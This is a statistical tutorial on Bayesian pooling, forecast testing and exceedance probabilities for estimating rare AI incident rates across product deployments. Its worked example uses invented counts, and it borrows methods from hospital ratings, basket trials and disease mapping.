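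OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that it is not expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit, 0.5 per 100,000, is above GPT-5's rate for extremism and slightly below GPT-5.2's. Estimates for rarer failures still have to come from the product's own history and from other products.

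## Pooling when the right groups are unknown

The companion app for teenagers had three incidents in 20,000 conversations. Pooling it with all six products, whose mean is 4 per 100,000, gives an estimate of 7.1. But it might belong with a smaller group of high-risk products whose mean is 12. A prior for that group with a = 6 and b = 0.5 has the same weight as before, 50,000 conversations, and raises the companion app's estimate to (6 + 3)/(0.5 + 0.2), or 12.9. The choice of group matters almost as much as the data, and the developer may not know which group is right.

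### Averaging over two possible groups

Instead of choosing, the developer can calculate how well each group predicts the count and average the two estimates accordingly. Before anyone knows a deployment's rate, the gamma-Poisson model gives the probability of y incidents as

P(y) = C(a + y − 1, y) × (b/(b + E))^a × (E/(b + E))^y

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from n. For the companion app's three incidents, this gives

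ordinary group: 4 × (5/7)² × (2/7)³ = 0.048

high-risk group: 56 × (5/7)⁶ × (2/7)³ = 0.173

If the two groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the high-risk group is now 0.173/(0.173 + 0.048), or 0.78. The averaged estimate is 0.78 × 12.9 + 0.22 × 7.1, or 11.6 per 100,000.

The probability of the medical pilot having zero incidents is 0.510 if it belongs to the low-risk group and 0.133 if it belongs to the high-risk group, so the probability that it belongs to the high-risk group is 0.21. The table shows the same calculation for all six deployments.

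| Deployment | Estimate if ordinary | Estimate if high-risk | Probability of high-risk group | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Consumer chat | 4.0 | 4.1 | 12% | 4.0 |
| B. Coding assistant | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1% | 2.1 |
| C. Tutoring | 6.4 | 8.0 | 55% | 7.3 |
| D. Companion app for teenagers | 7.1 | 12.9 | 78% | 11.6 |
| E. Medical pilot | 2.9 | 8.6 | 21% | 4.0 |
| F. New agent | 5.5 | 12.7 | 67% | 10.3 |

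The large products' estimates hardly depend on the group. The new agent's estimate nearly doubles, from 5.5 to 10.3, because of one incident. The companion app's 95% interval is now 3.6 to 21.9, wider than the 2.3 to 14.6 it had as an ordinary product, because it includes uncertainty about the group.

The mixture helps avoid missing a dangerous product, but it tends to overestimate the rate of an ordinary one. If the companion app's true rate were 20, its estimate would average 13.2 over repeated periods, compared with 8.6 when pooled with everything. If its true rate were 4, its estimate would average 6.2 instead of 4.0. At that lower rate, the app would have two or more incidents in 19% of periods, enough to make the high-risk group look more likely than the ordinary one.

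The result also depends on the prior odds. If the developer had given the high-risk group a prior probability of only 10%, three incidents would raise it to 29%, and the companion app's estimate would be 8.8.

### Hospitals pulled toward the wrong average

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published death rates for heart attack patients at each hospital on a website called Hospital Compare. Some small hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so the site's model shrank their rates toward a national average of about 15%. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) compared the model's results with those of an ordinary regression, using claims for 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. They concluded that the model underestimated how poorly low-volume hospitals typically performed.

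Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) also found that patients at higher-volume hospitals were less likely to die within 30 days of admission for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia.

No single small hospital had enough patients to show that the model was wrong. But George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) point out in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* that small hospitals as a group had plenty. Adding up the predictions for all of them made the error obvious.

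A developer can do the same calculation. The three smallest deployments had four incidents in 45,000 conversations, or 8.9 per 100,000, compared with 3.8 per 100,000 for the three largest. If the smallest deployments had the same underlying rate as the largest, they would still have four or more incidents about 9% of the time. This is a reason to suspect that smaller deployments are riskier, perhaps because they are newer, but six deployments are too few to establish it.

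The remedy is to let the average that each hospital moves toward depend on its volume:

average hospital effect = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1)

George and colleagues fitted this model to two years of Medicare records and tested it on the following six months. They estimated γ₁ at −0.106, with a 95% interval of −0.116 to −0.096. This means that, for patients with the same risk factors, the odds of death are about 61% higher at a typical hospital with ten heart attack cases in three years than at one with 1,000. The model predicted the later deaths much better than Medicare's model did. Letting small hospitals differ more from one another improved the predictions further.

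An official response came in a white paper commissioned by Medicare's administrators and a committee of statistical societies. Glance (2020) reports in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* that the white paper recommended that developers of such measures consider different shrinkage targets.

The remedy can be unfair to a small hospital that gives excellent care but has too few patients to prove it, because the hospital will look worse if other small hospitals do badly. George and colleagues say they are predicting mortality and do not claim that low volume causes deaths. For a developer deciding which products to review first, product size belongs in the model if it predicts incidents. If the developer is instead judging a team's work, it is harder to justify marking the team down for having a small product.

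### Exchangeable or not

Including volume works when the developer knows which feature matters and has enough units to estimate its effect. Cancer researchers have developed methods for when they do not know which groups are alike. In a *basket trial*, they give one drug to patients with several types of cancer that share a genetic mutation. Each cancer type is a "basket", often with only a dozen or so patients. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) explains that ordinary partial pooling tends to pull the baskets too far toward their common mean, so a drug that works in some cancers can appear to work in all of them.

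The *exchangeability-nonexchangeability model* (EXNEX), which Neuenschwander and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives each basket a way out. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) sets it out as follows, where θ_k is the log-odds of a response in basket k:

with probability q_k: θ_k ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

with probability 1 − q_k: θ_k ~ Normal(m_k, v_k)

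The first line is ordinary partial pooling, with μ and σ² estimated from all the exchangeable baskets. The second line gives the basket its own fixed prior, so the other baskets don't affect its estimate under that line. The data then update the probability of each line, as they did for the two groups above.

Readers can check a gamma version by hand. Suppose the companion app either belongs to the ordinary group, with a = 2 and b = 0.5, or stands alone, with a weaker prior that has the same mean, a = 0.5 and b = 0.125. With equal prior odds, the app has a 51% probability of belonging to the group, and its estimate is 8.9.

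Making the stand-alone prior even weaker raises the probability that the companion app belongs to the group, to 79% with a = 0.05 and b = 0.0125. Such a prior puts most of its probability on rates near zero, so three incidents are less probable under it than under the group's distribution. A developer who wants EXNEX to keep unusual products from being pulled toward the group therefore needs a stand-alone prior that puts enough probability on realistic rates.

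In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients each. A response rate of 15% meant that the drug did not work, and the target was 45%. They set each method's decision threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate when the drug worked in no basket. When the drug worked in exactly one basket, the false-positive rate in the others was 16.9% with ordinary partial pooling and 11.8% with EXNEX. When it worked in two to four baskets, ordinary partial pooling had false-positive rates of 22% to 42%.

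The next table comes from 20,000 simulations of each method, with true response rates that varied at random. Power is the chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Method | False-positive rate | Power | All five baskets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary partial pooling | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |
| Modified EXNEX, strict version | 2.7% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

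EXNEX kept most of the gain in power with fewer false positives. Its weakness is the prior probability q_k, which analysts usually fix at 0.5. Daniells and colleagues found that the data did not change q_k enough when baskets clearly differed. Their modified version first removes any basket whose raw response rate is not close enough to any other basket's. For each remaining basket, it sets q_k from the average overlap between that basket's posterior distribution and the others'. With the strictest cut-off, the false-positive rate was at most 11.2% in the scenarios with equal baskets, compared with up to 16.1% for EXNEX.

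That first step would work badly for the six deployments. The new agent's raw rate of 20 is not close to any other, but it comes from a single incident. A strict cut-off would remove the agent from pooling, although it has the least data.

One can also give the probability of exchangeability its own prior and learn it. This has no effect if each deployment has a separate probability, because averaging over a symmetric prior gives 0.5 again. It can help if many comparisons share one probability, as in *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials*, which uses several drug compounds to learn how often two populations respond alike.

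Pooling can also apply to only part of a statistical model. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) adds an option between full and no pooling, in which a group of patients borrows the shape of a dose-response curve but keeps its own baseline. A developer could similarly assume that a new AI model version multiplies every product's incident rate by the same amount, without assuming that the products started at similar rates. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* lets patient groups be alike in side effects but not in benefit, or the reverse. A developer could likewise pool two products' counts of self-harm incidents but not their counts of faulty code.

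### Which pairs share a rate

*Multisource exchangeability models* estimate which particular deployments a deployment resembles, whereas EXNEX estimates only whether it belongs to the group as a whole. The companion app might share its rate with any, all or none of the other five deployments, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible sets. The model pools the data completely within each set, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to sets that predict the counts well.

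The table is calculated for one possible partner at a time, with a 50% prior probability that the two share a rate. Each distinct rate has the usual prior with a = 2 and b = 0.5.

| Possible partner for the companion app | Probability of a shared rate | Companion app's estimate if shared |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 67% | 7.0 |
| New agent | 61% | 8.0 |
| Consumer chat | 45% | 4.0 |
| Medical pilot | 36% | 5.6 |
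| Coding assistant | 15% | 2.3 |

Only the coding assistant's probability moved far from 50%. Consumer chat's 200 incidents leave almost no doubt about its rate, but the companion app's three incidents are weak evidence of whether the two deployments have the same rate.

Complete pooling within a set also relies on the strong assumption that its members share one rate. If the companion app is assumed to share a rate with consumer chat, its estimate is consumer chat's rate, regardless of its own record. Daniells and colleagues tested a related method that averages over possible groupings of the baskets and pools completely within each group. When the drug worked in one basket, the method's false-positive rate was 13.2%, higher than EXNEX's.

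### Priors with heavier tails

A simpler way to protect unusual deployments is to keep one group but change the shape of its distribution. A normal distribution on the log scale makes rates far from the group mean extremely improbable, so it pulls them back strongly. George and colleagues warn that the estimates will be misleading if the mean is wrong, and suggest distributions with heavier tails, such as the t or the Cauchy. The Cauchy density for a departure u from the group mean is proportional to

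1 / (1 + (u/s)²)

where s sets its width. Its tails fall so slowly that, once a departure is large and well supported, the prior hardly pulls it back.

The next table compares a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.64 to a Cauchy prior whose middle half covers the same range. Both are centred on 4 per 100,000. In the second row, the companion app has a hypothetical eight incidents instead of three.

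| Incidents in 20,000 conversations | Raw rate | Estimate with normal prior | Estimate with Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 40 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

With eight incidents, the companion app's estimated rate keeps most of its high observed value under the Cauchy prior. With three, the two priors give similar estimates, because three incidents are too few to mark the app as a clear outlier. A heavy-tailed prior therefore helps with clear outliers but makes little difference in the ambiguous cases that make up most sparse data. It also doesn't help with a dangerous product that has had no incidents yet, because nothing in the product's record marks it as unusual.

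### Clusters with uncertain membership

Clustering drops the assumption of one main group. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies it to side effects in drug trials, where the data look much like AI incident counts. The case study has 23 groups of patients from five trials of treatments for skin conditions and hair loss, and each group had zero to five serious adverse events.

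The model divides the patient groups into clusters, and everyone in a cluster has the same event rate. The rates and counts follow the gamma-Poisson model. Because nobody knows the right clusters, the model considers many possible divisions and averages over them. Before seeing the counts, it gives each division a weight equal to the product, over its clusters, of

M × (n − 1)! × average similarity

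Here n is the number of units in the cluster, and a larger M favours more clusters. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on features such as drug, dose, condition and age, which the researchers weighted using their knowledge of the field.

A small example uses M = 2, as Yuan and colleagues did, and only two deployments, tutoring and the companion app. They share three of the four features in the invented table of base models, tools, safety instructions and users, so their similarity is 0.75. The weight for one cluster is 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, and the weight for two clusters is 2 × 2, or 4, if a single unit has a similarity of 1. The prior probability that they belong in the same cluster is 1.5/5.5, or 27%. Their incident counts double the odds, which raises the probability to 43%. The coding assistant shares only one feature with the companion app, so the same calculation gives them a prior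 probability of 11%, which their incident counts lower to 2%.

In the case study, clustering narrowed almost all the intervals and moved the estimates for groups with no events toward those of similar groups. Yuan and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of each of three scenarios to test how well the model detects a real excess of events. They set each method's threshold so that it raised a false alarm 5% of the time when no trial had an excess.

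| Method | Detected smaller increase | Detected larger increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering with all features | 56.6% | 74.3% |
| Clustering without age and sex | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| Simpler method with one background rate | 57.3% | 73.4% |

Clustering was no better than the simpler method, even though the test favoured it. The simulated rates depended only on drug and dose, the feature the model weighted most. If the developer's chosen features were less relevant to incident rates, clustering would probably do worse.

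The similarity term also loses influence as clusters grow. Suppose five deployments are identical in every feature and a sixth has nothing in common with them. Adding the sixth lowers the cluster's average similarity only from 1 to 0.67 but multiplies the factorial term by five. With M = 2, the prior probability that the sixth joins the other five is 63%. A developer with one large family of similar products should check that the formula does not assign every new product to that family's cluster.

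### Cutting links between neighbours

Instead of forming clusters, an analyst can start with a map or a similarity graph and remove links between neighbours that turn out to differ. Smoothing then continues across the remaining links. Lee and Mitchell (2012), in *Locally adaptive spatial smoothing using conditional autoregressive models*, do this in four steps:

1. Estimate every area's effect without using the map.
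2. Cut the link between two neighbours if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and keep it otherwise.
3. Fit the model again with the remaining links.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the links stop changing.

They tested the method on simulated counts for 271 areas of Greater Glasgow. When the map contained sudden steps in risk, the error in the estimated counts fell from 14.7% with the standard models to 9.6%. When it did not, the method and the standard models had about the same error. The method found 97% of the true boundaries and rarely reported false ones. However, the areas had about 40 events each, and the final estimates did not account for uncertainty about which links to cut.

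With the posterior intervals from the gamma-Poisson model, the overlap rule would cut only two of the 15 possible links between the six deployments, those from the coding assistant to consumer chat and to tutoring. The three smallest products would keep all their links because their intervals are so wide that they overlap with every other product's. The rule pools two products whenever there is too little evidence that they differ.

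A different approach uses outside information to decide which links to cut. Lee and Mitchell (2018), in *Boundary detection in disease mapping studies*, measure how much two neighbouring populations differ, for example in income or smoking. With one such measure z, they keep a link if

e^(−αz) ≥ 0.5

and estimate α from the disease counts. If α is 0.5, for instance, the model cuts every link where z is above 1.39. Estimating a single α is much easier than making a separate decision about hundreds of links.

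The model's accuracy then depends on the quality of the measure. In simulations, it found 99.97% of the true boundaries with a nearly perfect measure. With a weaker one it found 87%, but it also placed a boundary at 19% of the borders where none existed. With an uninformative measure, it found about 2%.

*Improved inference for areal unit count data using graph-based optimisation* (Lee and Meeks, 2020) goes back to choosing links from the counts, but uses counts from several periods. Its algorithm averages each area's departures from its expected level across those periods, then searches for a set of links that join areas with similar averages. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm improves the links around one area at a time and may miss the best solution.

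They compared this method with a fixed map, again for Glasgow. The table gives their results for the rarer events, with 10 to 30 expected in each area and period. Error is the typical error in relative risk, and coverage should be 95%.

| Sudden steps in risk | Periods | Error, fixed map | Error, estimated links | Coverage, fixed map | Coverage, estimated links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 62.8% | 95.5% |
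| None | 5 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| None | 9 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| Large | 1 | 0.204 | 0.208 | 94.6% | 89.1% |
| Large | 5 | 0.205 | 0.163 | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Large | 9 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 94.7% | 96.1% |

With one period of data, estimating the links increased the error, because the algorithm fitted them to noise. With nine periods and large steps, it cut the error by a quarter. The method needs the pattern of differences to stay similar over time, which is more plausible for Glasgow's neighbourhoods than for products that change model every few months. It also takes the logarithm of each count, so a developer would have to adapt it for months with no incidents.

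### Averaging over whole structures

Both of these link-cutting algorithms choose one set of links and treat it as correct. *A Bayesian localised conditional auto-regressive model* (Lee, Rushworth and Sahu, 2018) instead accounts for uncertainty about which links to include. Glasgow's map has 718 links but only 271 areas, so there is too little data to estimate each link separately. The method therefore uses data from earlier years to rank the links, then removes them one at a time in that order until none are left. This produces 719 candidate sets of links, and the model averages over them using the current year's data.

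For respiratory disease in 2010, the 95% interval for the number of removed links was 210 to 473. The data ruled out both keeping every link and removing every link, but left a wide range in between. In simulations, the method reduced the error in the estimated counts by 2% to 11% compared with the standard models. The simulated earlier years had almost the same pattern as the current one, so real gains could be smaller.

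The general formula is the one used for the two groups at the start:

averaged estimate = sum of (weight of structure × estimate under that structure)

*Bayesian model averaging* weights each structure by its posterior probability. This works well when one of the candidates is close to the truth. But there are 203 ways to divide six deployments into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten, so the developer usually has to choose a shortlist.

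*Stacking* instead chooses the weights whose combination of structures would best have predicted data left out of the fit, without assuming that any one structure is true. Suppose a developer has 100 deployments the size of the companion app, of which 50 had three incidents and 50 had none. One candidate structure puts all of them in the ordinary group and the other puts all of them in the high-risk group, so both are wrong. Model averaging gives the high-risk structure a weight of only 7%, because the ordinary one predicts the full set of counts slightly better. Stacking gives the high-risk structure 49%, which keeps both kinds of deployment in the predictions.

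Stacking weights would be unreliable with only six deployments, because one incident more or less could change them substantially. Neither method can recover a good structure that the developer didn't list. The best option in this example would be the original mixture, which lets each deployment have its own probability of being high-risk.

### Sparse counts cannot reveal their own groups

All these methods face the same objection. A product that needs pooling has too few incidents to estimate its own rate, and also too few to show which group it belongs to. For example, the companion app's probabilities of sharing a rate with other products were mostly between 36% and 67%. The group means of 4 and 12 were also assumptions, and six deployments are too few to estimate them reliably.

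Choosing the wrong group matters less as data accumulate. If the companion app had ten periods like the first, with 30 incidents in 200,000 conversations, its estimate would differ little between the ordinary group (12.8) and the high-risk group (14.4). The choice matters most for new and small products, whose own counts provide the least evidence about which group they belong in.

For these products, information about the group has to come from elsewhere, such as expert judgement. Suppose safety staff who know the companion app give it an 80% prior probability of being high-risk, because it encourages teenagers to discuss personal problems. Its estimate is then 12.5, compared with 9.9 if they had said 20%. Both figures are well above 7.1, so even sceptical experts would agree that pooling the app with everything else may understate its rate.

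The experts should give their probabilities before they see the incident counts, so that the counts aren't used twice. If they put the companion app at 78% because of its three incidents, and the analyst then updates that figure with the same three incidents, the probability rises to 93% and the estimate to 12.5.

More frequent events, such as near misses, can also help. A near miss is a conversation in which the model breaks a safety rule but nobody is harmed. Suppose every product has ten near misses for each incident. If the medical pilot had no incidents but 20 near misses, the near misses would be as informative about its incident rate as 20 incidents in 200,000 conversations. The probability that the pilot is high-risk would rise from 21% to 75%, and its estimate from 4.0 to 9.3.

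The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio. If the medical pilot had 20 near misses for each incident, perhaps because clinicians catch more of the model's mistakes before they reach patients, the right estimate would be 4.9. A developer can estimate the ratio from large products, which have enough of both kinds of event, but using it for a small product means assuming that the small product resembles them. The developer still has to decide which products are alike, but can now investigate this by reading a sample of near misses instead of waiting for someone to be harmed.

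## Testing a pooled model and acting on its estimates

The companion app's estimated rate has ranged from 7.1 to 12.9 per 100,000, depending on which products shared its prior. The developer doesn't know the true rate, so it can't check which estimate is closest, but it can test how well each model predicts incidents that weren't used to fit it.

### A forecast test

With a year of monthly data, the test could run as follows:

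1. Fit the model to the first six months.
2. Forecast each deployment's count for month seven, using that month's actual exposure so that the test concerns the rate and not the traffic.
3. Score the forecasts against the actual counts.
4. Add month seven to the data, refit, forecast month eight, and continue to the end of the year.

Each forecast should give a probability for every possible count. In the gamma-Poisson model, these probabilities come from the formula used earlier to compare two groups, with a + y replacing a and b + E replacing b. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) also gives this formula. After three incidents in 20,000 conversations, the companion app has a 28% chance of no incidents in the next 20,000, a 32% chance of one, a 21% chance of two and an 11% chance of three.

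Common measures of forecast error work badly for such small counts. If the medical pilot's true rate is 3 per 100,000, it has no incidents in 55% of periods. Forecasting zero every time would then give the lowest average absolute error, although it implies that the product is perfectly safe. Percentage error is undefined whenever the actual count is zero. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) therefore recommends scoring the whole forecast distribution.

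A *strictly proper* scoring rule gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. *Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression* (2024) uses only rules of this kind because they reward both calibration, or agreement with what happens, and sharpness, or narrow forecasts. The simplest is the *log score*:

log score = −ln(probability the forecast gave to the actual count)

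Lower scores are better. The next table shows scores for forecasts of invented counts for the following period, with exposure unchanged. The raw-rate and common-rate forecasts are Poisson distributions that treat the rate as known.

| Deployment | Next count | Raw rate | One common rate | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Consumer chat | 210 | 3.84 | 4.55 | 4.07 |
| B. Coding assistant | 17 | 2.58 | 9.73 | 2.84 |
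| C. Tutoring | 11 | 2.47 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| D. Companion app for teenagers | 1 | 1.90 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| E. Medical pilot | 1 | Infinite | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| F. New agent | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Total | | Infinite | 19.3 | 12.1 |

The pooled model scores best on only one deployment, but it comes second on the other five and has the best total. The raw rate fails completely on the medical pilot because a rate of zero gives any incident a probability of zero. Without the pilot, the raw rate would still do worse than the pooled model, by 11.8 to 10.8.

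The *ranked probability score* avoids infinite penalties, which can make a comparison useless. It is one of three proper scoring rules that *Fast Bayesian Estimation of Spatial Count Data Models* (2020) applies to counts. For each number k, it takes the forecast probability of k or fewer incidents, subtracts 1 if the actual count was k or fewer and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares. For the medical pilot, it is 1.00 with the raw rate and 0.38 with the pooled model.

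In total, the pooled model beats the common rate by 7.2 points, but 6.9 of them come from the coding assistant. The common rate did slightly better on each of the three smallest products. The developer should therefore report scores for small and large cells separately. It should also compare models cell by cell, as the software guide *prediction scores* advises, because some counts are hard to predict under any model. Each method loses about four points on consumer chat, for example, because so many counts near 200 are plausible.

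When a deployment has data from several past periods, a pooled model needs to outperform two raw rates, one from the deployment's whole history and one from the previous period alone. The previous period's rate is a strong baseline, since estimates from OpenAI's simulated conversations failed to outperform it in a preregistered test.

A new product has no history, so a separate test should leave out whole deployments. The Tanzanian test left out only single periods. If the developer leaves out the companion app's record, the log score for its three incidents is 3.0 under the ordinary group's prior and 1.8 under the high-risk group's. Repeating this for many past launches would show which pooling structure best predicts a new product's incidents.

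### Coverage in small and large cells

A model can have a good average score and still give intervals that are too narrow for some products. Suppose 90 of 100 cells are small and their 95% intervals contain the actual count 99% of the time, while the intervals for the ten large cells do so only 60% of the time. Overall coverage is 95.1%, almost exactly the intended 95%. Bursts of incidents could produce this pattern, since they affect large cells most.

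Small counts complicate the check because an interval often can't have a probability of exactly 95%. The new agent's forecast interval, "zero or one", has a probability of 96%, so coverage slightly above the stated level is normal in small cells. An alternative is to record where each actual count falls within its forecast distribution and plot the positions as a histogram. According to *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015), a U shape means the forecasts are too narrow and a hump in the middle means they are too wide, but low counts need an adjusted version of the plot.

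A year of data from three small deployments could reveal a severe coverage problem but not a moderate one, because it provides only 36 monthly counts. About two of those counts would fall outside their intervals at 95% coverage, compared with five or six at 85%.

### Agreement with raw rates

Comparing the pooled estimates with the raw rates from the same period would always make the raw rates look better, because they match themselves exactly, whereas the pooled estimate for the new agent differs from its raw rate by 14.5. In *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, Dong and Li (2026) call this "double-dipping" and explain that it favours models that follow the noise in direct estimates.

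Their alternative is to hold back part of the survey. They randomly divide the households in every sampled cluster into five groups, so each group is a smaller version of the whole survey. They fit the model to four groups, compare its estimates with weighted direct estimates from the fifth, and repeat this until each group has served as the test. The held-out estimates are noisy too, so the score needs two corrections:

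score = average squared gap − variance of held-out estimates + 2 × covariance of held-out and model estimates

Subtracting the variance removes the part of the gap caused by noise in the test data. The covariance term is needed because when a test group has unusually many literate women, the other four groups have unusually few, which moves the two estimates further apart.

One error remains. If the survey happened to reach unusually literate women in some province, all five groups are skewed the same way, and a model that follows the data closely looks better than it is. Nobody can measure this error from a single survey, but Dong and Li derive an approximate upper limit for it. When two models' scores differ by less than that limit, the comparison is inconclusive.

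The method was tested on 50 simulated surveys of Zambia's ten provinces, with known true literacy rates. One model used a default prior, and another used a prior that shrank the provinces' estimates far too strongly. The method favored the default model every time, by more than the limit. It was always inconclusive between two reasonable models, one at area level and one at unit level. Leaving out whole provinces, a common way to test such models, favored the over-smoothed model in all 50 surveys. Removing a province's data hardly affects a model that makes little use of it, but takes away much of the information a better model uses.

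Leaving out whole deployments is a suitable way to test predictions for new launches, but a developer should not use it to decide how strongly to shrink the estimates for products that already have data.

In the real 2024 survey of Zambia, the method again rejected the over-smoothed model but could not show which of the other two was better overall. It favored the area-level model in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, where the unit-level model had shrunk the estimates more. With 115 districts instead of ten provinces, fewer of the local comparisons were conclusive. For six deployments with a handful of incidents, many comparisons would probably be inconclusive.

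A developer that has only counts can split them to test the model. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Parker and Li, 2026) studies *data thinning*, which divides each estimate into independent training and test parts. The paper uses normal distributions, but the method also applies to Poisson counts. For the companion app, the developer could toss a coin to assign each of the three incidents to training or test, and give each part half the exposure. If two incidents go to training, the pooled rate is (2 + 2)/(0.5 + 0.1), or 6.7, which gives an expected 0.67 incidents in the test part, compared with the one observed. Repeating the split many times makes the result less dependent on any one set of tosses.

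Halving the data changes the comparison, because the weight on the companion app's own record falls from 29% to 17%. Kawano and colleagues show that small training parts favour simpler models and small test parts make the scores noisy, so no split is best for every model. The two parts are independent only if the assumed variance is right. A burst of incidents with one cause should go entirely into one part, or a model will seem to predict events that were already in its training data.

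### Ranking products and counting those above a limit

Even when a model passes these tests, a developer can reach wrong conclusions by using its estimates for the wrong purpose. Pooled rates have low error on average, but they vary less than the true rates do. For deployments the size of the companion app, the example's prior implies that true rates have a standard deviation of 2.8. The standard deviation of pooled rates is only 1.5, while that of raw rates is 5.3 because noise spreads them out.

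This matters when a developer counts how many deployments have an incident rate above a limit. For example, a developer might have 1,000 deployments of this size whose true rates follow the prior, and a limit of 10 incidents per 100,000 conversations.

| Method of counting | Deployments above the limit |
|---|---|
| True rates | 40 |
| Raw rates | 73 |
| Pooled rates | 3 |
| Sum of the probabilities of being above the limit | 40 |

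A deployment's pooled rate exceeds 10 only if it had six or more incidents, which is very rare, so counting the pooled rates above 10 misses almost all the deployments whose true rate is above 10. Adding up the deployments' exceedance probabilities gives the right total on average if the prior is right.

The exceedance probability is also better suited to decisions about one product. *Geostatistical methods for disease mapping and visualization* (2018) recommends it for finding places that may need urgent intervention because they are likely to be above a policy limit. When a + y is a whole number, anyone can compute it from the Poisson formula:

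P(true rate > limit) = P(a Poisson count with mean (b + E) × limit is at most a + y − 1)

For the companion app in the common pool, the mean is 0.7 × 10, or 7, and the probability of a count of four or fewer is 17%. The table shows the results for the four deployments with an appreciable chance of exceeding the limit.

| Deployment | Common pool | High-risk group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
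| C. Tutoring | 2% | 13% | 8% |
| D. Companion app for teenagers | 17% | 73% | 61% |
| E. Medical pilot | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| F. New agent | 9% | 69% | 49% |

The exceedance probability still depends on the pooling structure, but it makes that dependence easier to see. An estimate of 7.1 might look safe against a limit of 10, but a probability between 17% and 73% clearly leaves open whether the limit is exceeded.

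Rankings also need probabilities. In the common pool, the companion app's pooled rate is 7.1 and tutoring's is 6.4, but there is only a 55% probability that the companion app's true rate is higher, so ranking it above tutoring would be little better than chance.

### Hot spots that smoothing hides

Disease-mapping researchers have measured how often smoothing hides a *hot spot*, an area where the risk is truly high. In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) simulated cancer counts for the 532 wards of Yorkshire, England. They raised the risk in a few wards, fitted the BYM model and repeated this 100 times for each scenario. They flagged a ward if its estimated probability of above-average risk exceeded 80%.

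The table shows their results for single wards with raised risk surrounded by ordinary wards. The expected count is the number of cases a ward would have at average risk.

| Expected count | Estimate when true risk is 2 times average | Flagged | Estimate when true risk is 3 times average | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 6% | 1.06 | 8% |
| 5.4 | 1.05 | 30% | 1.31 | 74% |
| 21 | 1.12 | 76% | 1.86 | 100% |
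| 54 | 1.33 | 100% | 2.35 | 100% |

With 21 expected cases, a doubled risk appeared as an increase of only 12% on a map of estimated risks, but the probability rule detected it in three quarters of the simulations. Raised risk in neighbouring wards also helped detection. When four adjacent wards each had three times the average risk and about five expected cases, the rule flagged 95% of them.

At the group mean of 4 per 100,000, the companion app's expected count is 0.8, the same as in the first row. In that row, the rule flagged wards with a tripled risk about as often as it wrongly flagged ordinary wards, which was at most 10% of the time. The prior in the companion app example shrinks estimates less, so the same rule would flag the app in 43% of periods if its true rate were 12 and wrongly flag it in 5% if its true rate were 4. The difference probably arises because nearly all the Yorkshire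 wards had the same risk, so the model estimated little variation between them and shrank strongly. A developer with many ordinary products and one dangerous one could face the same problem.

Changing the model helped only in some cases. The variant that penalises absolute differences between neighbours performed about the same as the standard version. When a ward's risk was tripled and its expected count was above about 10, a mixture model that sorts wards into risk classes estimated the increase at more than 2.5-fold, but it usually missed smaller increases. *Discrete versus continuous domain models for disease mapping* (2018) found that a model with a continuous risk surface generally detected high-risk areas better than BYM, which shrank its estimates more, but the continuous model requires locations on a map.

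### Missed hot spots and false alarms

The right cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a product is above the limit, M the cost of missing it if it is, and R the cost of an unnecessary review. Reviewing the product is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means

p > R / (R + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. The companion app's probability of 17% in the common pool would then not justify a review, but the averaged probability of 61% would. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10% and the developer should review the app under either structure.

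The next table applies different cut-offs to the 1,000 deployments, of which 40 are truly above the limit.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | Products reviewed | Hot spots found | Hot spots missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 3 | 2 | 38 |
| 4 times | 20% | 26 | 10 | 30 |
| 9 times | 10% | 73 | 18 | 22 |
| 19 times | 5% | 198 | 28 | 12 |

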